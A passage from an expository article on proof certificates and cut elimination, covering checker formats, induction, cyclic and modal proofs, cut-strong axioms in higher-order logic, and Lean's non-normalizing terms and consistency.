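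A certificate that uses lemmas can also resemble the hints mathematicians give one another. *Proof Outlines as Proof Certificates* (Blanco and Miller, 2015) describes certificates that mean "use the obvious induction and the lemmas already proved". The certificate for x+y = y+x consists of the word "induction" and the numbers 2, 1 and 0. The 2 allows at most two lemmas on any branch, and the other numbers limit how often the checker may expand the definition of addition. The checker has to find the right lemmas, x+0 = x and x+(y+1) = (x+y)+1. Other versions of the format list the permitted lemmas or arrange them in a tree.

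### The measured cost of detail

A checker can turn a short certificate into a detailed one while checking it. Blanco and colleagues do this by checking the short certificate together with a second one that starts out blank. Both must lead to the same sequent proof, so whenever the search finds a term missing from the short certificate, it also adds that term to the second. MaxChecker, a separate program of about 200 lines, then verifies the detailed certificate without search.

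They tested this on proofs by Prover9, a resolution prover. Of the about 2,600 such proofs in the TPTP library, 978 used only rules that their format supported. Adding the substituted terms made certificates about 16% longer. Adding every detail made them 2.8 times as long on average, ranging from 1.02 to 6.54 times.

The λProlog checker needed at least six seconds for a certificate of 75,000 symbols in the least detailed format, mostly to find the missing details, but less than one second for a fully detailed certificate of similar size. This comparison slightly overstates the detailed format's advantage, because a detailed certificate of the same size describes a smaller proof. MaxChecker never took more than 0.01 seconds.

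Competitions for SAT solvers, which decide whether a propositional formula can be true, have required certificates in their main tracks since 2013. In *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs*, Libal and Steele (2017) check certificates in one such format, Trace, with a sequent kernel of a few dozen lines of Prolog. A Trace file lists derived clauses and the earlier clauses each was derived from, and the kernel again uses cuts. The kernel needs almost no search if solvers follow some restrictions when writing the file, but is much slower otherwise. The prototype could handle only small examples, which Libal and Steele attribute to its inefficient use of lists.

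### Connection proofs in HOL Light

Connection provers also refute a set of clauses, but they work backwards from one clause and match each of its literals with an opposite literal elsewhere. With the four clauses above, such a prover might start from p∨q and refute p and q separately:

- To refute p, it matches p with the ¬p in ¬p∨r, which leaves r. It then matches r with the ¬r in ¬p∨¬r, which leaves ¬p. This contradicts the p that it started from.
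- To refute q, it matches q with the ¬q in p∨¬q, which leaves p. In the basic calculus, it then has to refute p again, just as a tableau does.

The resulting proof is a tree of matches with one substitution for all the variables. Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *Machine Learning Guidance and Proof Certification for Connection Tableaux*, translate it into Gentzen's classical calculus, LK, inside the proof assistant HOL Light. For each match, the translation takes a clause from the assumptions, substitutes terms for its variables, splits it at its "or"s and closes the branch that contains the opposite literals. These steps use the left rules for "and", "for all" and "or", so they introduce no cuts, and rebuilding the proof requires no search.

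Färber and colleagues turned the provers leanCoP and nanoCoP into HOL Light commands in this way. With ten seconds per problem, the better leanCoP version proved 724 of 2,499 theorems from HOL Light's core library, and the better nanoCoP version proved 550. HOL Light's existing commands Metis and MESON proved 807 and 736. Metis and MESON probably had an advantage on these problems, since HOL Light's own proofs often rely on them. The figures also depend mostly on how well each program finds proofs, which Färber and colleagues try to improve with machine learning.

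### What LISA's kernel works out for itself

LISA moves a little work from the certificate to the kernel. Its kernel puts formulas into a normal form before comparing them, so that p∧q matches q∧p and ¬¬p matches p. Guilloud and colleagues chose laws for which this normalisation takes at most quadratic time. The laws do not include distributivity, so a proof has to derive (p∧q)∨(p∧r) from p∧(q∨r) explicitly. A kernel that recognised every propositional equivalence would have to solve the same coNP-hard problem as a checker for expansion trees.

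LISA's theorems can also contain placeholders for predicates and functions. One example from the same paper is

∀x(P(x)→P(f(x))) ⊢ ∀x(P(x)→P(f(f(x))))

After proving this once, a user can replace P and f with anything. Taking f(x) = x+1 gives the first doubling lemma from the proof of P(2³⁰), and f(x) = x+2 gives the second. Apart from some arithmetic, each of the 29 lemmas therefore needs only a substitution and a cut.

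### Exchanging proofs between tools

SC-TPTP lets proof assistants use results from automatic provers without trusting them. Cailler and Guilloud (2024) proposed the first version in *SC-TPTP*. It connected LISA with Goéland, a tableau prover. Now Prover9 and egg, a tool for reasoning with equations, can also write proofs in the format. LISA, HOL Light and Lean can rebuild these proofs for their own kernels, and a prototype for Rocq supports the intuitionistic part. With a common format, three provers and four proof assistants need seven interfaces instead of twelve. In LISA and HOL Light, a single command can send the pump goal to Goéland and rebuild the proof that comes back.

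Many provers replace quantifiers with new functions before they start, as in the step from ∀y P(y) to P(f(x)) in the discussion of Herbrand's theorem. A proof of the changed goal must still be converted into a proof of the original one. All known methods for removing the new functions can make a proof at least exponentially longer, even if it is cut-free. SC-TPTP avoids this growth by allowing terms of the form εx A(x), which stand for some object that satisfies A if there is one. With these terms, Guilloud and colleagues need only a linear number of extra steps, but the proof assistant must support the terms. HOL Light and LISA do, as do Lean and Rocq with extra axioms.

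LISA's kernel can also check the output of a type checker. *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?* (2026) describes a type checker for a system with dependent types, which can depend on values, as Lean's types can. Whenever the type checker finds that an expression has a certain type, it writes a proof of this in set theory for the kernel to check.

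## What breaks when there are axioms, induction or non-classical logics?

Gentzen's theorem covers pure logic, but most formal proofs are about numbers, lists or programs and rely on axioms about them. Adding such axioms to a calculus may make some cuts impossible to remove. The same happens with induction and in several non-classical logics, such as the modal logic S5, which adds "necessarily" and "possibly". Logicians have found repairs for all of these, but each removes something that a checker could otherwise use.

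### Cuts on axioms

The simplest way to add an axiom to the sequent calculus is to accept it as an extra initial sequent. Suppose we add p ⊢ q (if the pump runs, the tank fills) and q ⊢ r (if the tank fills, the alarm sounds). A cut on q then gives p ⊢ r.

Without cut, p ⊢ r has no proof. It contains no connectives, so only weakening or contraction could produce it. Read upward, these rules only drop or duplicate the p on the left and the r on the right, and no initial sequent consists only of those. A cut normally disappears when it reaches an initial sequent A ⊢ A, but the cut that derives p ⊢ r is already at the top of the tree, between two axioms, and can't be moved any higher.

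One repair is to write the axioms to the left of the goal, which gives p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r. Hetzl and Wong (2017), in *Some observations on the logical foundations of inductive theorem proving*, point out that this works even for theories with infinitely many axioms, because each proof uses only finitely many of them. The checker confirms that the added formulas are axioms, and every formula in the cut-free proof is a subformula of the goal or of one of those axioms.

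Sara Negri and Jan von Plato published another repair in 1998, which turns axioms into rules. The axiom "if p then q" becomes:

from q, p, Γ ⊢ Δ, infer p, Γ ⊢ Δ.

Reading the rule upwards, we can add q to the assumptions whenever p is among them. If an axiom's conclusion is a disjunction, its rule has one premise for each disjunct.

We can use this on the earlier Lean example, a ≤ b, b ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c+1. We need a rule for the transitivity of ≤ and one that adds n ≤ n+1 for any n. Reading upwards from the goal:

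| Step | New assumption | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ c | transitivity, from a ≤ b and b ≤ c |
| 2 | c ≤ c+1 | the rule for n ≤ n+1 |
| 3 | a ≤ c+1 | transitivity, from a ≤ c and c ≤ c+1 |

Now a ≤ c+1 is on both sides, so the branch closes without a cut. Cut elimination works again because the new rules change only atomic formulas (those without connectives or quantifiers), and only on the left. Since no rule builds an atomic formula on the right, we can move a cut on such a formula up the branch that proves it until the cut reaches an initial sequent.

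But a ≤ c still appears in the proof, and it isn't a subformula of the goal. The checker can rely only on a weaker property, that every formula with a connective or quantifier is a subformula of the goal. The others are atomic statements in the theory's vocabulary, and there may be infinitely many candidates, since the second rule could go on to add c+1 ≤ c+2, c+2 ≤ c+3 and so on. The checker also needs a separate trusted rule for each axiom.

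The method extends to geometric axioms, whose conclusions can also state that something exists. For some conditions beyond these, logicians use systems of rules, in which several linked rules must appear in a certain order in the proof (Ciabattoni and Genco, *Hypersequents and Systems of Rules*, 2018). A checker can no longer verify such a step from its premises and conclusion alone, because it also has to find the linked steps elsewhere in the tree.

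### An induction that needs a stronger statement

To prove something about all lists by induction, we prove it for the empty list and show that it stays true when we add an element at the front. The statement we prove this way, called the induction formula, sometimes has to be stronger than the goal.

*Theory Itrev*, from a tutorial for the proof assistant Isabelle, illustrates this with two functions that reverse a list. Here [] is the empty list, also called nil, and a·x is the list x with a added at the front.

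| Function | On the empty list | On a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| rev | rev([]) = [] | rev(a·x) = append(rev(x), [a]) |
| itrev | itrev([], y) = y | itrev(a·x, y) = itrev(x, a·y) |

The function itrev moves elements one at a time to the front of a second list:

itrev([1,2,3], []) = itrev([2,3], [1]) = itrev([3], [2,1]) = itrev([], [3,2,1]) = [3,2,1].

The goal is itrev(x, []) = rev(x). For the empty list, both sides are []. For the next step, we assume the equation for x and try to prove it for a·x. By the definitions, this means proving

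itrev(x, [a]) = append(rev(x), [a]).

We are stuck, because our assumption is about itrev(x, []) and not itrev(x, [a]).

Replacing [] with a variable y gives itrev(x, y) = rev(x), which is false. If x is [] and y is [1], the left side is [1] and the right side is []. The correct generalisation is itrev(x, y) = append(rev(x), y), and we have to assume it for all y at once because y changes at every step. Then the induction goes through:

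itrev(a·x, y) = itrev(x, a·y) = append(rev(x), a·y) = append(append(rev(x), [a]), y) = append(rev(a·x), y).

The second equality uses the assumption with a·y in place of y. The third uses a fact about append that needs its own induction. *A Divergence Critic for Inductive Proof* describes a program that proposes missing lemmas, and the program proposed this fact in a run that took 3.4 seconds.

Taking y = [] in the stronger statement gives the original goal. But the stronger statement is not an instance of any part of the goal, because every instance of the goal has [] as the second argument of itrev. Automatic provers therefore have to guess generalisations. *Getting Saturated with Induction* (2024), for example, adds a rule that tries induction on generalised versions of a statement as well as on the statement itself.

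We can write induction as a rule in two ways, where F is the induction formula and x is a new variable:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Proving F | Γ ⊢ Δ, F(0) and F(x), Γ ⊢ Δ, F(x+1) | Γ ⊢ Δ, ∀x F(x) |
| Proving and using F | the same two sequents and F(t), Γ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ Δ |

If the induction rule only proves the induction formula F, we need a cut to get from F to the goal. If the rule also uses F to prove the goal, we don't need the cut, but F disappears from the conclusion just as a cut formula does. LKID, a calculus by James Brotherston and Alex Simpson, takes the second approach. *A Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) explains that LKID has cut elimination but not the subformula property. Formulas that are not subformulas of the conclusion can still enter its cut-free proofs, but only as induction formulas.

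### Why arithmetic can't have both

Hetzl and Wong use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to show that cuts are unavoidable with the rule that only proves F. Peano arithmetic consists of basic axioms about addition, multiplication and order, together with induction for every formula. For each number k, a weaker theory allows induction only on formulas with at most k alternating groups of ∃ and ∀. Gödel's theorem implies that this weaker theory can't prove its own consistency, but full Peano arithmetic can prove the weaker theory's consistency for every k.

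The consistency statement, that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, is logically simple. It consists of one "for all" in front of a condition that a computer can test. If the statement had a cut-free proof for k = 3, then by the subformula property every induction formula in that proof would have few enough quantifiers for the weaker theory to allow it. The weaker theory would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

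Other finite rules don't help. Suppose a calculus proves everything that Peano arithmetic does, and its proofs contain only subformulas of the goal and of a fixed list of axioms. A proof of 0 = 1 could contain only formulas up to some fixed complexity, and Peano arithmetic can define truth for those formulas. If it can also verify that each rule preserves truth, as it can for ordinary logical rules, it can prove that every line of such a proof is true, and therefore that 0 = 1 has no proof. The calculus would then prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

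We can still write the induction axioms on the left of the goal, as with other axioms. The checker confirms that each has the right form, which is a matter of comparing patterns:

F(0) ∧ ∀x (F(x)→F(x+1)) → ∀x F(x)

The rest of the proof can then be cut-free, with every formula a subformula of the goal or of a listed axiom. The checker can rely on this, but the certificate's author can choose any formula as F.

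Listing the induction axioms a proof uses may be enough for a short certificate. Hetzl and Wong tested this on 53 proofs of problems from TIP, a library of induction problems. They gave a simple first-order prover the induction axioms from each proof and had it search for the rest. It succeeded on 48 within the one-minute limit, taking 3.3 seconds on average. The problems are small, so the result may not carry over to long mathematical proofs.

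Blanco and Miller's certificates can state the induction formula explicitly or use "obvious induction", which reads it off the current sequent. For itrev, the formula read off the sequent would be too weak and the proof would get stuck, so the certificate would have to supply the stronger formula or prove the stronger statement first.

*Progress in Computer-Assisted Inductive Theorem Proving by Human-Orientedness and Descente Infinie?* (2009) objects that these differences matter little in practice, because efficient proofs in pure logic also need lemmas. That is a fair point about proof search, but the differences matter more for a certificate format. Banning formulas that are not subformulas of the theorem would make some proofs in pure logic very long but keep every theorem provable, while in arithmetic it would make some theorems unprovable.

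### A rule with infinitely many premises

Cut elimination and the subformula property both return if we allow infinite proofs. The ω-rule (omega-rule) replaces induction:

from Γ ⊢ Δ, A(0) and Γ ⊢ Δ, A(1) and Γ ⊢ Δ, A(2) and so on, infer Γ ⊢ Δ, ∀x A(x).

We can rewrite any proof by induction using the ω-rule. To prove A(3), for example, we start from A(0) and apply the induction step three times, with a cut each time. We do the same for every other number, and the ω-rule combines the results. Each premise of the ω-rule is an instance of A(x), so no induction formula disappears between the premises and the conclusion.

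Kurt Schütte showed in 1951 that Gentzen's method removes cuts from these infinite proofs. The heights of these proofs are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, starting with ω. Removing cuts can raise the height to towers such as ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), much as it produces towers of exponentials in finite proofs. For proofs that come from Peano arithmetic, the height stays below ε₀, the limit of these towers.

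A machine cannot read infinitely many premises, but it can read a program that produces the proof of A(n) for any given n. It would then have to verify that the program works for every n, which is another statement about all numbers and normally takes induction to prove.

The checker can still rely on individual cases, although checking even a million of them does not prove the general statement. If A has no quantifiers, the cut-free proof of each A(n) is finite and contains only subformulas of A(n). A similar rule for lists would have one premise for each list, and the premise for [1,2,3] needs little more than the calculation above.

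### Proofs that loop

An infinite proof can have a finite description if it repeats itself. Cyclic proofs do this with finite graphs in which a branch may end by pointing back to an earlier sequent.

A talk by Kimura, Nakazawa and Saotome (2021), *Failure of Cut-Elimination in the Cyclic Proof System of Bunched Logic*, includes an example about even and odd numbers. Let E(x), O(x) and N(x) mean that x is even, odd and a natural number. By definition, 0 is even, x+1 is odd if x is even, and x+1 is even if x is odd. To prove that even numbers are natural numbers, we read upwards:

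| Step | Sequent to prove | How we got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E(x) ⊢ N(x) | the goal |
| 2 | O(y) ⊢ N(y+1) | x is y+1 for some odd y (the case x = 0 is immediate) |
| 3 | O(y) ⊢ N(y) | y+1 is a natural number if y is |
| 4 | E(z) ⊢ N(z+1) | y is z+1 for some even z |
| 5 | E(z) ⊢ N(z) | z+1 is a natural number if z is |

Step 5 is step 1 with z in place of x, so the proof points back to step 1. We didn't have to invent an induction formula.

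A checker for ordinary sequent proofs would reject any proof that contains a cycle. This one is sound because each pass around the cycle takes apart the definitions of "even" and "odd" and reaches a smaller number, and natural numbers can't keep decreasing forever. A checker for cyclic proofs therefore has to confirm a global trace condition, which requires every infinite path through the graph to take apart an inductive assumption infinitely often. A program can do this, but it has to examine the whole graph as well as each step.

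Automatic provers use cyclic proofs for separation logic, which describes computer memory. Kimura, Nakazawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Failure of Cut-Elimination in Cyclic Proofs of Separation Logic* that some statements with cyclic proofs cannot be proved this way without cuts.

Two definitions of a chain of memory cells show how this happens. Let x↦y mean that the memory is a single cell x that points to y, and let A∗B mean that the memory splits into two separate parts, one satisfying A and the other B.

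- ls(x, y) is either x↦y or, for some z, x↦z ∗ ls(z, y).
- sl(x, y) is either x↦y or, for some z, sl(x, z) ∗ z↦y.

Both describe a chain from x to y, but ls takes it apart from the front and sl from the back. Suppose we want to prove ls(x, y) ⊢ sl(x, y). Taking ls apart twice gives

x↦z ∗ z↦w ∗ ls(w, y) ⊢ sl(x, y).

To unfold sl, we need the last cell of the chain, which is still inside ls(w, y). We can only remove cells from the front, so the sequents keep growing and never repeat.

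The lemma x↦z ∗ sl(z, y) ⊢ sl(x, y), which adds a cell at the front of an sl chain, solves the problem. After taking ls apart once, we point back to the goal to turn ls(z, y) into sl(z, y). We then apply the lemma by cutting on x↦z ∗ sl(z, y), which is not a subformula of the goal. The lemma has its own cyclic proof, which takes sl apart from the back.

Saotome, Nakazawa and Kimura (2021) proved that cut elimination fails for cyclic proofs in the logic of bunched implications, even when the inductively defined predicates take no arguments. *Counterexample to cut-elimination in cyclic proof system for first-order logic* (2021) used two predicates for addition to prove that it also fails for first-order logic with inductive definitions. The paper also lists cyclic systems that work without cut, including one for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing how programs behave over time.

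Some provers guess cut formulas during the search, as *A study for recovering the cut-elimination property in cyclic proof systems* (2022) describes. Saotome, Nakazawa and Kimura showed in *Restriction on cut in cyclic proof system for symbolic heaps* that allowing only "presumable" cut formulas, those that could turn up in a cut-free search from the goal, makes some theorems of a simple form of separation logic unprovable. Saotome and Nakazawa (2025) found in *Cyclic-proof Systems for Symbolic Heaps Require Cut Formulas Outside Initial Signatures* that proofs may also need symbols outside the original problem's vocabulary. A checker for these proofs can check the individual steps and the trace condition, but it has to accept lemmas that contain such symbols.

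### A modal theorem that needs a cut

In modal logic, □A means "necessarily A", and ◇A, which is short for ¬□¬A, means "possibly A". In S5, □A is true when A is true in every possible world. The formula p→□◇p is valid in S5 because if p is true in one world, then p is possible in every world.

The standard sequent calculus for S5 adds two rules to classical logic. □Γ stands for a list of formulas that all begin with □.

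| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| T | A, Γ ⊢ Δ | □A, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| 5 | □Γ ⊢ A, □Δ | □Γ ⊢ □A, □Δ |

Rule 5 lets us conclude that A holds in every world, so the other formulas in the sequent must have the same truth value in every world. Formulas that begin with □ do, but p may not.

Ciabattoni, Lang and Ramanayake (2023), in *Cut-restriction*, give this proof of the theorem, with ◇p written out as ¬□¬p:

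| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □¬p ⊢ □¬p | initial sequent |
| 2 | ⊢ ¬□¬p, □¬p | ¬ right, from 1 |
| 3 | ⊢ □¬□¬p, □¬p | rule 5, from 2 |
| 4 | p ⊢ p | initial sequent |
| 5 | ¬p, p ⊢ | ¬ left, from 4 |
| 6 | □¬p, p ⊢ | rule T, from 5 |
| 7 | p ⊢ □¬□¬p | cut on □¬p, from 3 and 6 |

One use of → right then proves p→□◇p.

Line 7 has no proof without cut. Rule 5 can't produce it while p is on the left, and if we drop p by weakening, the remaining sequent ⊢ □¬□¬p is not valid. Gentzen's procedure would move the cut above rule 5, joining lines 2 and 6 to give p ⊢ ¬□¬p, but we can't then apply rule 5 because p is on the left.

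The cut formula □¬p is a subformula of □¬□¬p, so the cut is analytic and the proof keeps the subformula property. Mitio Takano proved in 1992 that every theorem of S5 has a proof in which all cuts are analytic. A checker for S5 can therefore still reject any formula that is not a subformula of the theorem, and when a certificate omits a lemma, it has to try only subformulas.

### Several sequents at once

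Grigori Mints removed the cuts from S5 in 1968 by building proofs from hypersequents instead of single sequents. A hypersequent is a list of sequents separated by vertical bars, which mean "or". In S5, we can think of each sequent as a statement about its own world. The hypersequent is valid if, however we assign worlds to the sequents, at least one sequent holds in its world.

The proof below uses the rule called MS in *Bounded-analytic sequent calculi and embeddings for hypersequent logics* (Ciabattoni, Lang and Ramanayake, 2021). The rule lets formulas that begin with □ move into a sequent of their own, since their truth doesn't depend on the world.

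| Line | Hypersequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □¬p, p ⊢ | as in line 6 above |
| 2 | □¬p ⊢ \| p ⊢ | MS, from 1 |
| 3 | ⊢ ¬□¬p \| p ⊢ | ¬ right, from 2 |
| 4 | ⊢ □¬□¬p \| p ⊢ | rule for □ in the first sequent, from 3 |
| 5 | p ⊢ □¬□¬p \| p ⊢ □¬□¬p | weakening in both sequents, from 4 |
| 6 | p ⊢ □¬□¬p | merging two identical sequents, from 5 |

Because p is in a separate sequent, it doesn't interfere when we introduce □ in line 4. The proof is cut-free and contains only subformulas of the goal. A checker can test each line as before, though it needs extra rules for moving, adding and merging sequents.

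The extra structure complicates proof search because a hypersequent can contain many sequents. For some logics that lack weakening or contraction, *Hypersequent Calculi Have Ackermannian Complexity* (2026) gives bounds on the search that grow faster than a tower of exponentials of any fixed height. S5 is much easier, since deciding its theorems is coNP-complete, as in classical propositional logic. Other modal logics need still more structure. *Nested Sequents for Intuitionistic Multi-Modal Logics* (2025) uses trees of sequents for logics whose modalities come in opposite pairs, such as "always in the future" and "always in the past".

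### Restricting cuts instead of removing them

Ciabattoni, Lang and Ramanayake instead keep ordinary sequents and limit the cuts. In a 2021 paper, they convert hypersequent proofs into sequent proofs. Wherever a proof uses MS to move a formula □A, they make two proofs of the goal, one with □A added on the right and one with it added on the left, and join them by a cut on □A. The cut is analytic because □A already appeared in a cut-free proof. In our example, A is ¬p, and the result is the seven-line proof with the cut on □¬p, apart from some weakenings and contractions.

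The paper also covers logics for which analytic cuts may not be enough. One is Gödel logic, which is intuitionistic logic with the extra axiom (p→q)∨(q→p). Its proofs need cuts only on formulas (A→B)∨(B→A), where A and B are subformulas of the goal. These formulas need not be subformulas of the goal themselves, but a goal with eight subformulas allows at most 8 × 8 = 64 of them. The checker can compute the list from the goal and reject any other lemma.

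The 2023 paper works on sequent proofs directly. Suppose that a proof has a cut on a foreign formula □C, and that rule 5 introduced □C in the step from □D ⊢ C to □D ⊢ □C. The method replaces the cut on □C with a cut on □D:

1. In the branch that proves □C, it replaces □C on the right with □D. The step that introduced □C becomes the initial sequent □D ⊢ □D.
2. In the branch that uses □C, it replaces □C on the left with □D. Where the proof takes □C apart, the earlier proof of □D ⊢ C supplies what is needed.

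Rule 5 still applies in both branches because □D also begins with □. The new cut is either analytic or on a smaller formula, so repeating the process eventually leaves only analytic cuts. If the step that introduced □C contained m other formulas, the method may have to cut on all of them, which can create 2^m branches.

Ciabattoni and colleagues give conditions on the rules of a calculus that guarantee the method works. S5 and a version of it with several kinds of necessity both meet these conditions. The conditions do not cover every logic, and extending the method to logics without weakening or contraction is an open problem.

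### Turning worlds into objects

A checker can also avoid modal rules altogether by translating the goal into first-order logic. Let R(x, y) mean that world y is possible from world x, and let P(x) mean that p is true in world x. Then p→□◇p becomes

P(w) → ∀v (R(w, v) → ∃u (R(v, u) ∧ P(u))).

In S5, R is symmetric, and we can turn this axiom into a rule using Negri and von Plato's method. Reading the proof upwards, we assume P(w) and R(w, v). The symmetry rule then adds R(v, w), and taking w for u finishes the proof without cut.

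Libal and Volpe (2018), in *A general proof certification framework for modal logic*, use such a translation to check certificates from several kinds of modal prover. Their kernel is a first-order sequent checker written in 93 lines of λProlog. The same kernel works for all of these provers, but users must also trust the translation. The implementation covers only the basic modal logic K, which places no conditions on R. Libal and Volpe expect to extend it to logics whose conditions on R are geometric axioms, which would include S5.

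## Do proofs in Lean have a usable cut-free form?

Lean proofs have no cut-free form that helps a checker the way cut-free proofs do in pure logic. We can remove the lemmas from a particular Lean proof, but the subformula property then excludes almost nothing, and the general procedure for simplifying proofs may never stop. This matters because much machine-written mathematics is in Lean, including code for about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

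### "For all predicates"

Lean's logic is higher-order, so "for all" can range over properties of objects (predicates) as well as over objects. For example, ∀P (P(a)→P(b)) means that b has every property that a has. Logicians call this a Leibniz equation because it is one way to define a = b.

We can use a statement such as ∀P (P(a)→P(b)) by replacing P with any property that the language can express, including one that ignores its object. For example, let P(x) be "the moon is full" for every x. Then P(a) is the formula s from the earlier proof about the moon. We can obtain any other formula C in the same way, by letting P(x) be C for every x. So if instances count as subformulas, as they do for ∀x, every formula is a subformula of ∀P (P(a)→P(b)), and a checker that tests for subformulas would accept any formula.

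Benzmüller, Brown and Kohlhase (2009), in *Cut-Simulation and Impredicativity*, show that a proof can use this to do the work of the cut rule. Suppose we have proved the two premises of a cut on C:

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ ⊢ Δ, C | proof of the lemma |
| 2 | C, Σ ⊢ Π | use of the lemma |
| 3 | C→C, Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π | → left, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ∀P (P(a)→P(a)), Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π | ∀ left, with C for P(x), from 3 |

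A cut would have given Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π. Line 4 has one extra assumption, which is trivially true, and C has disappeared as it does in a cut.

Benzmüller and colleagues call an assumption cut-strong if it can replace any cut using a fixed number of extra steps. In their calculus, a Leibniz equation needs 3 extra steps per cut. If the goal already has such an equation on the left, a proof with 10,000 steps, 500 of them cuts, becomes a cut-free proof with at most 10,000 + 500 × 3 = 11,500 steps. The proof's length does not grow by a tower of exponentials, because the new proof still contains all the lemmas.

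Many standard axioms are cut-strong too:

| Assumption | Meaning | Extra steps per cut |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz equation | b has every property that a has | 3 |
| Equality by relations | every relation that links each object to itself also links a to b | 4 |
| Choice | some function picks, for each property that anything has, an object with that property | 7 |
| Functional extensionality | functions with the same values are equal | 11 |
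| Boolean extensionality | equivalent propositions are equal | 14 |
| Comprehension (one instance) | there is a property that x has exactly when x = x | 16 |
| Induction | if 0 has a property and it passes from each number to the next, all numbers have it | 18 |
| Description | some function picks the right object whenever exactly one object has a property | 25 |

For induction, we can see why by putting C for P(x), which gives

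C ∧ ∀x (C→C) → ∀x C.

The middle part is trivial, so a proof of C in one branch lets us assume C in the other.

These results are about Church's type theory, which is simpler than Lean's. But the derivation needs only a quantifier over predicates and the → left rule, and Lean has both. Lean's induction principle also quantifies over every predicate, and its standard axioms include Boolean extensionality and choice.

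Foreign formulas can enter a proof when ∀P is on the left of ⊢, where axioms go. When it is on the right, as in ⊢ ∀P (P(a)→P(a)), we have to use a new name for P, so no foreign formula can enter.

Benzmüller and colleagues conclude that being cut-free is a poor test of whether a calculus suits automatic search. They recommend turning axioms such as Boolean extensionality into rules. A prover has to guess two formulas to use Boolean extensionality as an axiom, but with a rule it can start from the goal A = B and prove each side from the other.

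That rule alone is too weak. Let a and b be propositions and q a property of propositions. The sequent a, b, q(a) ⊢ q(b) is valid, since a and b are equal if both are true, but no rule applies to it. Two further rules reduce it to q(a) = q(b) and then to a = b. The resulting calculus covers both kinds of extensionality without cuts. Benzmüller and colleagues leave similar rules for induction and choice to future work.

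### A proof that never finishes simplifying

We removed the `have` from an earlier Lean proof by replacing the lemma's name with its proof. This is one kind of reduction step, which replaces a function applied to an argument with the function's body and fills in the argument. Other reduction steps unfold definitions or carry out calculations. A term is in normal form if no more steps are possible. In type theory, such a term is the usual counterpart of a cut-free proof.

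Abel and Coquand (2020), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, found a Lean proof that has no normal form. It relies on these features:

- Propositions are impredicative, which means that a statement about all propositions is itself a proposition. We can therefore apply it to itself.
- Proofs are irrelevant, which means that Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.
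- Given a proof e that A = B, the function `cast` turns a proof of A into a proof of B. If A and B are the same proposition, `cast` reduces to the original proof without inspecting e.

The proof also uses Boolean extensionality, which makes any two true propositions equal. Let T be the proposition ∀A (A→A), where A ranges over propositions. Both T and T→T are true, and the identity function `id` proves T→T. Now define

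```
δ = fun z => z (T → T) id z
ω = fun A a => cast e δ
```

The function δ takes a proof z of T and returns a proof of T. It applies z to the proposition T→T and to `id`, which gives a proof of T→T, and then applies that proof to z.

The term ω is a proof of T. Given a proposition A and a proof a of it, A and T→T are both true and hence equal. `cast` uses a proof e of this equality to turn δ, which proves T→T, into a proof of A.

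Since δ turns proofs of T into proofs of T, we can apply it to ω:

| Step | Term | How we got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ω | the start |
| 2 | ω (T→T) id ω | put ω for z in δ |
| 3 | cast e δ ω | put T→T for A in ω |
| 4 | δ ω | both sides of e are now T→T, so `cast` disappears |

Reduction has returned to the start and will go round forever.

The theorem has a normal proof, `fun A a => a`. The example shows that we can't rely on reduction to turn a given proof into a normal one, not that some theorems have no normal proof.

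Gentzen's procedure avoids such loops because an instance A(t) always has a lower rank than ∀x A(x). But here, instantiating T at the proposition T→T gives (T→T)→(T→T), which is larger than T.

Impredicativity alone doesn't cause the loop. Coquand's *Reduction Free Normalization for a proof-irrelevant type of propositions* (2021) proves normalization for a system "very close" to Lean's, with impredicative, irrelevant propositions but no `cast`. The proof assistants Agda and Rocq offer a kind of irrelevant proposition that restricts what a proof can do with an equation, and Gaëtan Gilbert proved normalization for a version of this without impredicativity.

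The loop also doesn't stop us from expanding the `have`s in a particular Lean proof.

### Why Lean is still consistent

Logicians often use normalization to prove a theory consistent, much as they used cut elimination for pure logic. They show that no normal term could prove a contradiction, and then that every proof has a normal form. The second step fails for Lean, so this argument isn't available. But the failure of normalization doesn't produce a contradiction, and δ ω proves only the harmless statement T.

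Another argument for consistency interprets Lean's types as sets. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. Every proof denotes an element of the set for its proposition, so a false proposition can't have a proof. Reduction may change a term's form but not what it denotes. All the terms in the loop denote the one element of T, so the argument doesn't depend on reduction terminating.

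This argument depends on set theory being consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (a kind of very large infinite number) is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino add that the two systems prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about numbers and sets of numbers.

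Carneiro's 2019 proof is for Lean 3. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that the proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, which has more kinds of data type and a new equality rule for structures. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker that has a newer consistency proof, which also uses a model in set theory and does not need normalization.

Abel and Coquand tested their terms in Lean 3.4.2. In a discussion that Cheval (2022) started, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich listed the big changes to the theory in Lean 4: mutually defined data types, the rule for structures, and built-in evaluation of Booleans and numbers. None of these changes removes a feature that the loop needs.

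The developers changed the kernel's logic again in 2026. Version 4.34.0 includes stricter rules for declaring data types (Lean, 2026), which don't affect `cast` or proof irrelevance. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) mentions a wider "Kernel Logic Renovation" meant to make checkers easier to write. That goal doesn't require normalization, although one reported change concerns how the kernel compares terms.

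### How far should we unfold definitions?

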